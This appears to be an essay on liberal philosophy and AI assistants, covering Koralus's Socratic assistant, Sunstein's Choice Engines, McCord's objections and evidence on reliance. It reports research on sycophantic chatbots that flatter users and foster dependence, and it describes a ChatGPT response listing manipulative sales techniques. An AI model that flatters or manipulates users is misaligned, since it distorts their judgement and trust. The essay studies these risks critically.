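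In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus applies these ideas to AI assistants. He begins by arguing that modern life keeps adding choices that people lack the time and knowledge to make well, which leaves them with a dilemma. If they refuse AI's help, they will lose agency, especially when they compete with others who accept it. If they let AI frame their choices, they may lose autonomy, because someone else's priorities will determine where they end up.

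One proposal is to have AI nudge people towards what is good for them. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar known for defending nudges, argues that nudging is unavoidable because every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus replies that this is like calling the unplanned layouts of many old cities "urban planning", which hides the difference between a street that grew up gradually and one that an official designed.

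Koralus thinks this difference matters because gradual, unplanned processes can correct themselves. In science and in markets, many people try things separately and respond to what happens, and he considers this ability to adapt more valuable than anything it has produced so far. He therefore judges a nudge partly by how it affects people's ability to learn, even when it currently steers them toward the right choice.

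Koralus's example is the workplace pension. Until the 1990s, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, so accepting whatever the employer offered was sensible, but it gave them little practice in financial planning. When reforms made planning necessary, many were unprepared, and employers began to enrol them in a plan by default. These plans often hold index funds, which buy shares across a whole market. Markets might become less stable if enough people's savings go into such funds, or privately owned AI companies might capture much of the economy and leave the funds behind. Koralus doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that a default which suits people now may stop suiting them, and by then they will be out of practice at choosing for themselves.

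Sunstein has suggested that AI could improve nudges by tailoring them to each person, since crude nudges often miss their target. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for instance, do little for people with poor self-control and mostly affect people without that problem, who dislike the labels. Koralus asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings they hated, and argues that people would have one only if somebody else controlled what it did. He then describes several ways central control of personalised nudges would go wrong.

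The public could no longer see how it was being nudged. People can argue about whether a label should be on a bottle because they all see the same one, but if Mara sees a warning and her neighbour doesn't, they have no shared message to object to. A general notice that an assistant may contain nudges in the public interest would help about as little as cookie banners on websites do.

People would also learn less from experience. Every nudge relies on a model of how the world works and which actions turn out well. If an assistant leaves out the options its model rates badly, nobody tries them, and nobody finds out if the model was wrong. People also partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an assistant involved in most of Mara's decisions could strengthen its own influence by changing the standards she uses to decide things, including whether to keep using it. Outsiders would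 have an incentive to exploit any centrally set criteria, just as companies already pay consultants to get them into ChatGPT's answers. The system could update its own model and values, but then the public would have even less control over it.

Part of Koralus's argument depends on nudges being powerful. Yet he says Sunstein exaggerates how much framing governs our choices, and cites researchers who found no remaining evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If ordinary nudges do so little, they can't have done much damage to anyone's ability to learn either. Koralus's warning therefore holds only if AI makes nudges considerably stronger, or at least puts them into so many decisions that small effects add up.

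### An assistant that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to help people think without choosing their conclusions for them, and he takes philosophy teaching as the model. He contrasts this teaching with rhetoric, which is used to convince an audience for a practical purpose, whether or not that brings anyone closer to the truth. In his view, the recommendation systems behind social media and shopping sites have automated rhetoric.

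Suppose someone thinks that knowledge is true belief with a good justification, and that looking at a watch is a good justification for believing that it is noon. Another person asks them to imagine looking at a watch that shows noon when it is noon, but the watch has stopped. Asked whether they would know the time, most people say no and change their minds about what knowledge is. Someone else raised the question, but the new view is still theirs because they reached it by their own standards.

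Koralus explains this with the idea of erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning). A judgement is in equilibrium if a person would still hold it after considering the questions relevant to it. She doesn't have to ask them all, because doing so would paralyse her. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for instance, needn't wonder whether there are better friends at another table. A person only has to respond to relevant questions when they come up, and arrange her life so that the easy choices are usually ones she would stand by. For example, if she stocks her fridge with care, she can eat what she finds there without further thought.

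In the same account, Koralus shows how a harmless-looking prompt can undermine autonomy. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry through a delivery service. Left alone, he would pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and he would choose the same after more thought. Then a banner asks whether he has seen what is most popular today. He worries about missing out and orders that instead, although popularity isn't a reason he would endorse on reflection. The banner undermined his autonomy even though it only asked a question and left all his options open, so the test is whether a question helps a person reach a judgement that will last.

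Koralus says a good philosophy tutor makes sure that a student has faced the main questions about a subject and isn't merely repeating a view. The tutor's opinion affects which questions come up, but the student can disagree with the tutor and still do well. An AI tutor would draw on what he calls inquiry complexes, organised sets of questions that a community has learned to ask about a subject. If Mara were deciding whether to go out on a Thursday, the AI would leave the decision to her, but it might first ask what she would miss, whether tiredness was her real reason for staying in, and whether she would want, a year from now, to have stopped going.

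Koralus adds conditions to stop the tutor from becoming another means of control. Users should own and configure their assistants, and be able to choose among competing assistants and among questions from different communities. Their conversations should be private enough to protect freedom of thought, since people censor themselves when they expect others to read what they say. He also wants the assistants to learn from one another, but only in ways their users authorise.

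Someone still has to select the questions a Socratic assistant asks. An insurer could build one that asked about blood pressure every evening and never about friendship, even though each question was fair. Koralus answers that the system must itself be seeking the truth, and that a market would let users go elsewhere. But a market may not reward such assistants, because people mostly want quick answers, and a company that supplies them will probably outsell one that supplies good questions. Koralus sees no reason in principle why his design couldn't work, but says it poses significant conceptual and technical challenges.

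### Technologies that protect freedom

Liberals also worry about which technologies arrive first. For the past two centuries, making people better off and making them freer have usually gone together. When women gained the right to enter any profession, they became freer and the economy grew. But the two aims can conflict when someone pursues one hard enough. A government that cared only about health might want everyone to carry an assistant like Mara's, with no way to turn it off.

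AI may advance welfare, or at least the parts of it that we can measure, faster than it advances liberty. It makes whoever controls it better at reaching a goal, and a developer can train a system to raise a measurable quantity such as step counts or sales. Training a system to leave people alone in the right ways is harder, and fewer customers will pay for it. AI would also increase some people's power to rearrange things that others care about.

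The proposed remedy is to speed up technologies that protect people's boundaries. Encryption is the best example, because a message that takes an instant to encrypt can take a supercomputer centuries to break. Similar mathematics could let a country prove it is keeping a treaty without opening its computers to inspectors, or let someone use an AI on a rented machine without the machine's owner reading the conversation. The remedy also includes better defences against airborne disease, because a government facing an engineered plague would have a strong excuse to take emergency powers.

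Police who can't break encryption can threaten the person who knows the password. Encryption also protects people plotting to harm others. These tools make it harder to snoop on everyone, which is valuable because AI could make that easy, but they don't protect a person the state has already decided to arrest.

### Five rules for a liberal AI

The arguments so far suggest five rules that a developer could try to build into an AI system:

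1. Serve the aims of the person using the system, as she understands them.
2. Do not manipulate her or anyone else.
3. Keep exit open, so that she can ignore the system, change its settings or move to a competitor with her records.
4. Refuse to help anyone violate other people's rights.
5. Strengthen her reasoning where the decision matters to her, and otherwise don't pester her.

AI companies already publish rules for their models, and none of the rules here would look very strange among them. The difficulties come in applying the rules to real requests. Suppose the owner of a haulage firm wants his 400 staff to oppose a local road charge. He asks an AI to write software that will read their messages on the company chat system, estimate each person's politics, and reorder the news in the staff app until more of them agree with him.

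The owner is the user, so the first rule favours helping him. But the software would manipulate the staff by hiding its purpose and choosing stories according to what each worker is susceptible to. They could escape it only by resigning. The software would also use messages they wrote for another purpose to influence how they vote. The AI should refuse, so the rules against manipulation and violating rights have to take priority over the rule about serving the user.

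The AI could still help the owner argue his case, since Mill would protect his freedom to express his opinions. It could draft a signed letter giving his reasons, which he would send to everyone in the same form without tracking who opened it. Even this is somewhat problematic, because he can dismiss the people who read it, which is the kind of power Pettit objects to. The AI might suggest a line promising that nobody's job depends on agreeing, but it can't make him keep the promise.

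The owner might also split the work into separate requests for a tool that summarises staff messages by topic, a news app that learns from clicks, and a way to test which headlines change people's survey answers. Each tool has ordinary uses, so an AI that saw only one request would probably help. To catch him, the developer would have to store and compare its customers' requests, which conflicts with the privacy that Koralus wants.

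### Hard cases

**Conflicting freedoms.** The fourth rule assumes that we know what people's rights are. Mill held that someone may publish the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but may deserve punishment for expressing it to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house. An AI asked to write a speech expressing that opinion would need to know where the user meant to give it.

Rights can also conflict across generations. Schmidt (2023), in *The freedom of future people*, argues that liberals should care about the freedom of people not yet born, and may restrict some freedom now to protect it. He cites Germany's Constitutional Court, which overturned a climate bill because it postponed too many emissions cuts. An assistant that serves one user can't settle how to share freedom between her and her great-grandchildren. Liberals can reply that legislators should decide this and that the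 AI should follow fair laws, but they then need a way to tell which laws are fair.

An AI assistant may serve preferences that it formed itself. Mara now wants to stay at home on Thursdays, perhaps because of a year of prompts from her assistant. Mill saw custom shape people in the same way, until they had no inclination except for what is customary. The assistant could help by recording what Mara said she wanted at the start, showing her how it had changed, and letting a rival system question her about it. These measures would reveal the change, but not which set of wishes is really hers. The liberal can at least insist that nobody should change her wishes on purpose without telling her.

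Mill thought that only people with mature faculties had the right to interpret experience in their own way, and he accepted that the young need training. So an assistant for a six-year-old shouldn't simply do what she wants. But suppose her parents tell it to say that God exists, and she asks whether that is true. If it obeys, they are using it to shape her beliefs, and if it gives its own answer, it overrules them about her upbringing. It could decline to answer, tell her that people disagree, and suggest she talk to her parents. They might then take the assistant away, and on liberal principles it shouldn't try to stop them.

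A gambler with an addiction who asks an AI assistant for tonight's odds may have a different aim in the morning. He can use the solution that Pettit's Andrea found for her drinks cupboard and tell the assistant in advance to refuse him, and it will hold him to that. If he hasn't, the fifth rule allows it to ask whether he wants to go on, but it must then either help or decline. Liberals who want it to decline have begun to choose for him, but letting it help means accepting that some people will ruin themselves.

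A dictator is also an individual user. If he asks for a list of people likely to oppose him, the fourth rule requires the AI to refuse, even where his own laws permit the request. The AI therefore can't rely on local law to define people's rights, so whoever trains it has to define them. This protects dissidents, but it also means a company in California may decide what a government on another continent can do with the company's software, even if that government is elected and has a reasonable claim. Millions of AIs that each serve their own user faithfully could also let the most ambitious users gain enough power to dominate the rest, and rules for individual assistants can't prevent that by themselves.

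### The split among classical liberals

Classical liberals, who want free markets and a small state, disagree about whether the law should regulate AI. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, a critic's account, describes the dispute around Dean Ball, who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and says he opposes almost all AI regulation. After leaving the government, Ball and Ben Buchanan, his counterpart under President Biden, called in a newspaper article for "appropriate guardrails", especially against catastrophic risks. Many of Ball's former allies, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, denounced him as a turncoat. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, convened a council on AI ethics that expressed deep reservations about the technology but endorsed no particular regulation.

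Compact argues that the classical liberal case against intervention no longer makes sense. Classical liberals opposed intervention because competition makes everyone richer and state control leads to tyranny. But leading figures in the AI industry predict a permanent underclass, and many of them, it claims, believe they are building an instrument of world government. If so, leaving them alone would amount to supporting a plan to remake the world from above.

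Ball replied that he doesn't expect AI to produce a single world authority. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. Much of that change was imposed on people, he wrote, and it turned out for the better, though a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it. The comparison is partly fair, but nineteenth-century factories needed workers, who could strike, while AI may not need workers.

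Both camps fear concentrated power, but they disagree about whether the state or the companies will hold more of it. The haulage owner's request makes it hard to avoid choosing which to rely on, because if one AI refuses him, he can look for another that won't. Liberals who trust the market have to hope that no capable company will sell him one, while those who don't will need a law to prevent the sale.

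## Whether AI can steer people and leave them free

The haulage owner could influence his staff only by hiding what his software was for. Plenty of steering is open and well meant, but liberals disagree about that too. Cass Sunstein, whose defence of nudges Koralus criticised, thinks AI could steer people towards better choices and leave them as free as before, or freer. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) starts from the liberal commitment to autonomy and dignity, and from Mill and Hayek's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. He argues that a well-designed system can respect all this and still correct people's mistakes.

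### What a Choice Engine does

Sunstein is concerned with bad choices that people make because they lack information or have biases, such as present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens now. Either problem can lead people to impose costs on their future selves. He calls these costs internalities, to distinguish them from externalities, the costs people impose on others.

Laws meant to help usually treat everyone alike, so they often help the wrong people. Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, a longer paper that makes much of the same case, reports that calorie labels and warnings on sugary drinks seem to do least for people with poor self-control, who may end up eating the same food and feeling ashamed. Reports on household energy use save money on average, but some people would pay not to receive one. Automatic enrolment in a savings plan may change nothing for people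 who would have joined anyway, while harming others who lose by joining and never get round to leaving. In each case, the policy can look good on average while making some people worse off.

Sunstein's remedy is the Choice Engine. A person tells it about herself and what she wants, and it recommends one or more options. If she wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, it gives her a short list. This doesn't require advanced AI, but a chatbot can do it for almost any choice. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. He knows a lot about dogs, and the eight breeds it listed matched his tastes almost perfectly.

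An engine can steer people weakly or strongly. It might only show a menu, or label one option "Best For You" and show the others on request. It might display an "are you sure?" prompt and require several extra clicks from anyone who chooses a pension plan with high fees. Sunstein also describes an engine that forbids every plan except the one it rates best. That would be coercion, so his claim that engines preserve freedom can apply only to those that let people decline the recommendation.

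Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, describes "coercive paternalists", who think the evidence of human error greatly strengthens the case for mandates and bans, which people can't decline. Sunstein takes this view seriously. In *Brave New World?* he treats freedom of choice as a presumption that proof of serious self-harm could overcome. He keeps the presumption mainly because people differ, so a rule that protects one person from a mistake may force another to make one.

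### Two people buy a car

For example, suppose Tomas drives a long way to work and is choosing between a petrol car and a hybrid that costs $3,000 more. The hybrid would save him $800 a year in fuel for ten years. Money he gets later is worth less than money he has today, because he could invest today's money. Discounted at 4% a year, the savings are worth about $6,490 now, so the hybrid would leave him roughly $3,490 better off.

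He may well buy the petrol car. Gillingham and colleagues, whom Sunstein cites, studied car buyers' response when a wrongly stated fuel economy figure was corrected. Using the same 4% rate, they estimated that buyers treat a dollar of future fuel costs as equivalent to only 16 to 39 cents on the price of the car. If Tomas thinks like that, ten years of savings feel to him like something between $1,040 and $2,530, and he won't pay $3,000 for them. (Sunstein's own example is a car that costs $800 more and saves $8,000 over ten years. Even the most short-sighted buyer in this range would pay that.)

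Mara walks to work and drives a third as far as Tomas. The hybrid would save her about $267 a year, savings worth $2,160 today in total, so it would cost her $840 more than it saved. A law requiring everyone to buy hybrids would help Tomas at her expense, and a label showing the average driver's savings would mislead her. An engine that based its advice on the mileage each of them entered would recommend the hybrid to Tomas and the petrol car to Mara, who could still buy the hybrid if she liked how quiet it was. The proposal is attractive because the engine corrects Tomas's mistake without causing Mara to make one, and it takes no option away from either of them.

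Sunstein would also allow the engine to count harm to other people. Suppose Tomas could buy an electric car that would cost him $2,000 more than the hybrid, counting price and fuel, but would emit three tons less carbon dioxide a year. If each ton does $100 of damage, a figure Sunstein uses for simplicity, the reduction is worth $300 a year, or about $2,430 in present value, so the electric car moves to the top of the list. Sunstein suggests that an engine could show the ranking with and without carbon, or include carbon only when the buyer asks.

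Sunstein admits that research conflicts on whether car buyers neglect fuel costs. Several studies found that buyers switch to different cars when petrol prices change, which suggests that they consider fuel costs carefully. But Duncan and colleagues found that many people buy a standard car when a hybrid would save them money, even when nothing else about the standard car obviously explains the choice. Allcott and Knittel found that giving buyers a lot of information about fuel costs didn't change which cars they bought.

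This last result is awkward for a Choice Engine. Perhaps the buyers had already thought about fuel and preferred a different car, in which case the engine has no mistake to correct. Or perhaps they kept ignoring fuel costs, in which case informing them won't help and the engine would have to push them.

A lot of money depends on the answer, because governments already regulate on the assumption that drivers get this wrong. When the Obama administration set fuel economy standards, it estimated the benefits at $633 billion over fifteen years. Only a small part of this came from cleaner air and lower carbon emissions. According to Sunstein, 84% was money drivers would save at the pump, which they could have saved without regulation by buying more efficient cars.

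### What could go wrong, and what the law could do

Sunstein expects some engines to be bad. One that relied on a few facts, such as age and income, would be nearly as crude as a label. Language models also show some of the same biases as people, and may have others that nobody has identified.

He also warns that designers may want people's money. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, and it gave him ten techniques. One was to quote the monthly payment instead of the full price. Another was to make the target car look like good value by displaying a slightly more expensive but less attractive one beside it. The guide began and ended with remarks about ethics, which a dealer could easily ignore.

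Personalisation makes this worse, because the information that lets an engine correct someone's bias also lets a dealer exploit it. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) argue that personalisation is largely responsible for both the benefits and harms of algorithms in consumer markets, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. Sunstein says in *Liberal AI* that illiberal AI is already in use.

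For these reasons Sunstein wants legal safeguards. He would update consumer protection law to cover AI and have regulators check whether engines present options in deceptive or manipulative ways. The law might also restrict hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than another on offer, such as a pension fund identical to another except for a higher charge. He asks whether an engine's designer should count as a fiduciary, someone legally obliged to put a client's interests first, but doesn't answer the question.

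Rules about fees and dominated options would do nothing about Mara's choir, because an evening of singing isn't a worse version of an evening at home. A fiduciary duty might do more, because the insurer would have to show that it had ranked her evenings for her benefit and not to reduce its claims.

### McCord's objections

Even perfect enforcement of these laws wouldn't satisfy Brendan McCord of the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists who want AI to serve human flourishing. In the institute's *Brave New Nudge*, he argues that the greatest danger of a Choice Engine comes from it working as intended.

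McCord's most philosophical objection concerns the person the engine is supposed to serve. Sunstein wants people to get what they would choose if they were "adequately informed and free from behavioral biases". No such person exists, so someone has to decide what she would be like. McCord says the engine necessarily does this when it classifies one wish as a preference and another as a bias. The user thinks she is getting closer to what she really wants, but the system has constructed that want.

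In the car example, if Tomas is paying 25% interest on a credit card, he should discount the fuel savings at 25%, which makes them worth about $2,860. He is then right to refuse the hybrid and pay off his debt. An engine that used 4% for everyone would wrongly classify his refusal as present bias, but one that asked him about his debts would get the right answer. Much of what looks like a dispute over values can be settled by asking one more question about the person's circumstances.

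But suppose Tomas has no debts and simply cares more about this year than about nine years from now. Sunstein acknowledges this difficulty with the example of John, who regards next year's John as a different person and doesn't much mind if that person suffers. Sunstein then assumes that a person remains the same person over time, so disregarding his own future welfare is a mistake. Most people would probably agree, but this is still a philosophical assumption, and a widely used engine would apply it to millions of people who had never considered it.

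Letting people choose their own engine helps less than one might hope. Sunstein imagines a Keep It Simple engine, which shows a few options and a little information, and a Tell Me Everything engine, which shows everything. People could be asked which they want. Alternatively, he suggests, AI could set the default by predicting which one each person would choose if she were informed and unbiased. A prediction about what this hypothetical person would want would then guide the choice of engine as well as the choice of car.

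McCord calls the result "constitutional drift", in which the system gradually takes over setting a person's priorities while she feels she is becoming more rational. Mara could be an example. The engine recommended the petrol car because she drives so little. If her choir met across the city, she drives so little partly because her assistant kept putting the choir last, and the engine's advice fits a life that another piece of software helped to arrange.

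McCord also objects that relying on an engine weakens judgement, which he compares, following Mill, to a muscle. If an engine usually chooses better than Mara does, it makes sense for her to accept its advice. But the more she accepts, the less she practises choosing and the further she falls behind the engine, which gives her still more reason to accept. After ten years she still has every option she started with, and her choices turn out well, so she passes both tests that McCord attributes to Sunstein, welfare and freedom of choice. Neither test distinguishes her from someone who chooses equally well without the engine.

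By then the right to decline is of little use to her, since she no longer has the judgement to know when to use it. She is also less likely to notice if the engine's owner changes its settings to suit himself. McCord thinks a manipulative engine exploits the same habit of deferring that people develop with a good one, so if Sunstein's liberal AI succeeded, it would leave people more vulnerable to the illiberal kind. He expects some people to be harmed more than others. People brought up to deliberate would use an engine to get information and then decide for themselves, while others would let the engine decide.

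This would also weaken Sunstein's legal protections. A regulator can test engines without waiting for complaints, but it can't easily find out that a recommendation was wrong for Mara in particular unless she notices and says so.

### What Sunstein can say in reply

Sunstein does not reply to McCord directly in *Liberal AI* or the papers before it, but one of his arguments applies. In *Second-Order Agency*, Sunstein (2024) distinguishes making a choice from deciding whether and when to make it oneself, and calls the latter second-order agency. Some people enjoy choosing a car, while others find it an immense burden, and someone who hands a choice to a doctor, an employer or an algorithm is also exercising her agency. Sunstein added AI to that list in a seminar, *Second-order agency*, at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. An institution that makes people choose for themselves when they would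 rather not is being paternalistic, and Sunstein remarks that this "might not be very nice".

McCord doesn't propose to force anyone, but a government that accepted his argument and banned "Best For You" labels would override people like Tomas, who may care a good deal about his children but have no interest in cars. He could spend the time a label saves him on decisions that exercise his judgement more.

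Cars are also a poor example of the decline that McCord fears, because most people buy one only every few years and get almost no practice at it anyway. They get far more practice from daily choices, such as what to eat, how to answer a friend or where to spend the evening. An engine for big, rare purchases would therefore save people the most money and weaken their judgement least. Mara's assistant deserves the suspicion instead, because it takes over the small choices she makes all the time.

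Sunstein can also repeat that options have to be arranged somehow. McCord compares someone who uses an engine with someone who weighs the alternatives and questions her own priorities. But many buyers face a salesman on commission, in a showroom where the most profitable car stands by the door. An engine working for the buyer would be an improvement on that. Koralus's comparison with old cities doesn't help here, because somebody designed the showroom too.

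This does not justify every kind of delegation. Second-order agency only helps someone who has decided to delegate, and Mara never did. Her insurer supplied the assistant, and it began arranging her evenings as well as sorting her messages. People who delegate must also be able to tell whether the arrangement is working and end it if it isn't. A patient who relies on her doctor can ask another doctor, and doctors can lose their licences for serious misconduct. If McCord is right that reliance weakens judgement in general, it will also weaken the judgement people need to decide what to delegate. Sunstein's reply works if the loss stays within the delegated task, and whether it does is an empirical question.

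### Does relying on AI weaken judgement?

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative experiment, which tested what happened when pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4, then one of the most capable AI models. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. They had four ninety-minute sessions, covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. A control group practised with textbooks and notes. Another group could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer.

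The researchers then took the AI away and tested everyone. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the control group:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils with the ordinary chatbot used it as a "crutch" during practice and so did worse on their own. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the harm.

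McCord cites the 48% and the 17% correctly but leaves out GPT Tutor. The omission favours his argument, because the tutor's results suggest that the harm depends on how a system is designed rather than on using AI as such. But pupils with the tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group and learned no more. Both systems would have seemed very successful if judged only by how well people performed while using them, and a company that sells a Choice Engine will normally have only that kind of measurement.

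Most of Sunstein's engines are more like GPT Base than GPT Tutor, because they give an answer, such as "Best For You", where a Socratic assistant of the kind Koralus wants would give hints. If the result carries over from mathematics, an engine that asked Tomas to guess his fuel costs before showing him the figure would do less damage than one that only ranked the cars. It would also be slower and more annoying, and he might stop using it.

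There are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over completely. The pupils were in class to learn mathematics, while most people buying a car don't want to become good at buying cars. Mathematics problems have the same right answers for everyone, but what makes a good evening for Mara depends on her. The trial also shows only that pupils learned less new material, not that anyone lost a skill they already had. It therefore supports McCord's fear for a generation that grows up with Choice Engines better than his picture of an adult whose judgement deteriorates.

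His evidence about adults is weaker. He cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, while, he writes, "believing they were 24% faster". He adds the two figures to get a gap of 43 percentage points between perceived and actual performance. But the 24% appears to be a forecast the developers made before they started work. If so, the gap is between what they expected and what happened, and doesn't measure how well they judged their own performance while working.

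Speed is also a poor measure of judgement, because a developer who takes longer may be checking the code more carefully, and one who finishes early may not understand what she has written. The trial doesn't fit McCord's account of growing reliance very well either. In that account, people defer to the engine because it outperforms them, but the early-2025 tools in the trial made the developers slower.

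The trial is more damaging to Sunstein's argument. If experienced professionals overestimated how much a tool would help with work they knew well, ordinary people may be poor judges of what to delegate, and second-order agency depends on judging that well. McCord also cites Fernandes and colleagues (2025), who found that people with more knowledge of AI assessed their own AI-assisted performance less accurately. This finding is consistent with the trial, but it is a correlation, so it doesn't show that using AI made anyone's self-assessment worse.

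### Flattery and the wish to come back

A Choice Engine could also affect people's judgement by agreeing with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports several experiments with flattering chatbots, including one in which people talked live with a chatbot about a conflict. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship than those who did not.

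They also preferred the flattering AI. They rated the quality of its replies 0.38 points higher, trusted its morals 0.31 points more, and rated themselves 0.51 points more likely to use it again. That last increase was slightly larger than the 0.43-point rise associated with each extra point on the experiment's measure of favourable attitudes to AI.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that competition will produce good engines. Tomas could tell from his fuel bills that a car recommendation was bad. Someone whose assistant keeps telling her that her sister is to blame for their quarrel has no such evidence that the advice is bad, and may give the assistant five stars. However, the experiment measured dependence only by what people said they intended to do after the conversation. It didn't track whether they came back, or whether their judgement in later quarrels got worse.

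*Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of what it calls disempowerment patterns in real conversations with Claude, uses a list of warning signs to pick out conversations for closer review. Some signs concern facts, such as when an assistant endorses a conspiracy theory, invents a statistic or makes a confident claim about what somebody else is feeling, and the user accepts it without question. Others concern values, such as when the assistant delivers a confident moral verdict instead of helping the user work out her own view, or tells her what she ought to prioritise.

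By this last standard, a laptop recommendation is harmless because the buyer has already said she wants a light machine with a long battery life. Mara's assistant comes much closer to failing the standard. It ranks an evening at home above the choir, which assumes that sleep matters more to her than friendship, though she never told it so. The list helps distinguish choices where people state their own aims from choices where the system supplies them. A record of a conversation can't show much more than that. It may show that a user went along with the assistant, but not what she would have decided without it, or how well she decides a year later.

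### The study nobody has done

No study has yet measured how years of relying on AI affect people's judgement. Such a study would be difficult, partly because of McCord's objection about the imaginary chooser. If researchers scored people by how closely their choices matched the engine's recommendations, heavy users would score well whatever had happened to their judgement. Researchers could instead count the money people saved, which would work for choosing a car but not for choosing how to spend an evening.

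Researchers could instead measure abilities that people need whatever they value. They could ask people to write down what matters to them in a decision, then see whether those people notice when a recommendation goes against it. They could also check whether people can explain a choice without repeating the engine's explanation, and whether people change their minds when they learn something relevant.

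A test could randomly assign several thousand volunteers to an engine that gives recommendations, an engine that asks questions first, or no engine at all. After three or four years, the researchers would take the engines away and give everyone kinds of choices they had never delegated. They would also slip in some advice altered to favour the seller. If McCord is right, people who had relied on recommendations would do worse on the unfamiliar choices and miss the altered advice more often. If these people did badly only on the kinds of decision they had handed over, Sunstein could reasonably say that they had given up a skill they didn't want, much as most drivers have given up reading maps.

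## The case for public control over AI

Suppose that study found no harm, and Mara's judgement was as good after ten years with a good Choice Engine as it was before. On the republican view, freedom means not being subject to unaccountable power. Mara would still be unfree in this sense, because her insurer could change her assistant's settings at any time. A better assistant wouldn't help much, since some company would control that one too. The republican remedy is to make whoever controls AI answer to the people it affects, through courts, regulators and elected governments.

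### Domination by algorithm

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, makes this argument about algorithms that most people already encounter, those that choose advertisements and rank posts on social media. He applies Pettit's test of domination by asking whether users have any "antipower", meaning some way to hold the companies accountable.

Hamilton begins with individuals. A man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements for rings don't appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has stopped him from doing anything, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid what the advertising system might do, much as a slave flatters a master to keep him in a good mood. Hamilton admits that the stakes here are low, but he thinks they rise when platforms promote some posts and bury others, because this can influence what people believe.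 For example, Americans worry that China could use TikTok in this way, and they would have no means of holding its Chinese owner to account.

Hamilton concedes that recent research has dispelled some fears about algorithms radicalising people, but he argues that domination requires only the power to influence people, whether or not anyone uses it. But if an algorithm turns out to be bad at changing minds, its owner doesn't have much power over minds, used or unused. Owners clearly do have power over what people can see, and most of Hamilton's political examples concern that power.

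Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk's X censored some posts at the government's demand. In Myanmar, the military used Facebook to incite hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company had to decide whether to block it. In both cases, executives abroad made a political decision for people who had no say over them. OpenAI once cut off a man who had used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor. Hamilton thinks this may have been reasonable, but a private company had still intervened in an election. He argues that national governments struggle to control such companies, which operate across borders and change their products faster than legislatures can respond.

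People can delete their accounts, but Hamilton doesn't think this gives them much antipower. Avoiding Google's data collection would mean almost entirely disconnecting from the internet, even for work. And someone who leaves social media still lives under politicians elected by people who stayed.

Hamilton wants companies to explain each recommendation to users and make it easy to override, as some already do with "Not Interested" buttons. Mara could then find out why the choir was at the bottom of her list and move it up. But he puts more weight on political institutions. He argues that the people's representatives should regulate AI, and that citizens should be able to appeal against its decisions to a human or another automated system. Since the companies are multinational, he wants supranational bodies like the European Union to do much of this. That would give regulators more power over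 companies but put regulators further from voters, who would need some way to hold them to account as well.

### Harm to people who never chose the system

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) explains why giving every user full control of her own AI, as a liberal might propose in reply to Hamilton, wouldn't be enough. The paper distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In the paper's example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, the system has failed him because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care, the system has done what he wanted but harmed other people.

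This kind of harm can occur without a bad operator. In a city where everyone has a devoted AI assistant, each assistant might book tables at three restaurants every Saturday, wait to see which one its user prefers, and cancel the other two an hour before dinner. The users would be delighted, but the restaurants would lose money, and anyone booking by telephone would find every table taken. The five liberal rules don't clearly prevent this, because the assistants haven't manipulated anyone and nobody has a right to a table. A deposit would solve the problem, but only if somebody could impose it on everyone.

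Korinek and Balwit would accept some harm to third parties. They think an AI that displaces some workers may be worth having if it creates enough value. Someone then has to weigh the gains against the losses. A rule that adds up everyone's welfare might favour a system that makes most people richer and warehouse workers poorer, while a rule that gives priority to the worst-off might rule it out.

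Voting may not settle the matter either. Suppose three people vote on whether a public assistant should give priority to health, money or companionship. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers money, then companionship, then health, and Cem prefers companionship, then health, then money. By two votes to one, health beats money, money beats companionship, and companionship beats health, so whichever wins, a majority would have preferred something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that, given a few modest conditions, no method of combining people's rankings can avoid such failures unless one person dictates the result.

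Korinek and Balwit therefore want AI to follow the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as saving lives, and they note that such agreements are often written down as rights. Where people disagree, society may let operators choose or leave the conflict to politics. They also observe that larger groups generally agree on less. This is a difficulty for Hamilton, because a body governing AI for many nations would have the least agreement to work with.

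### When an assistant won't buy meat

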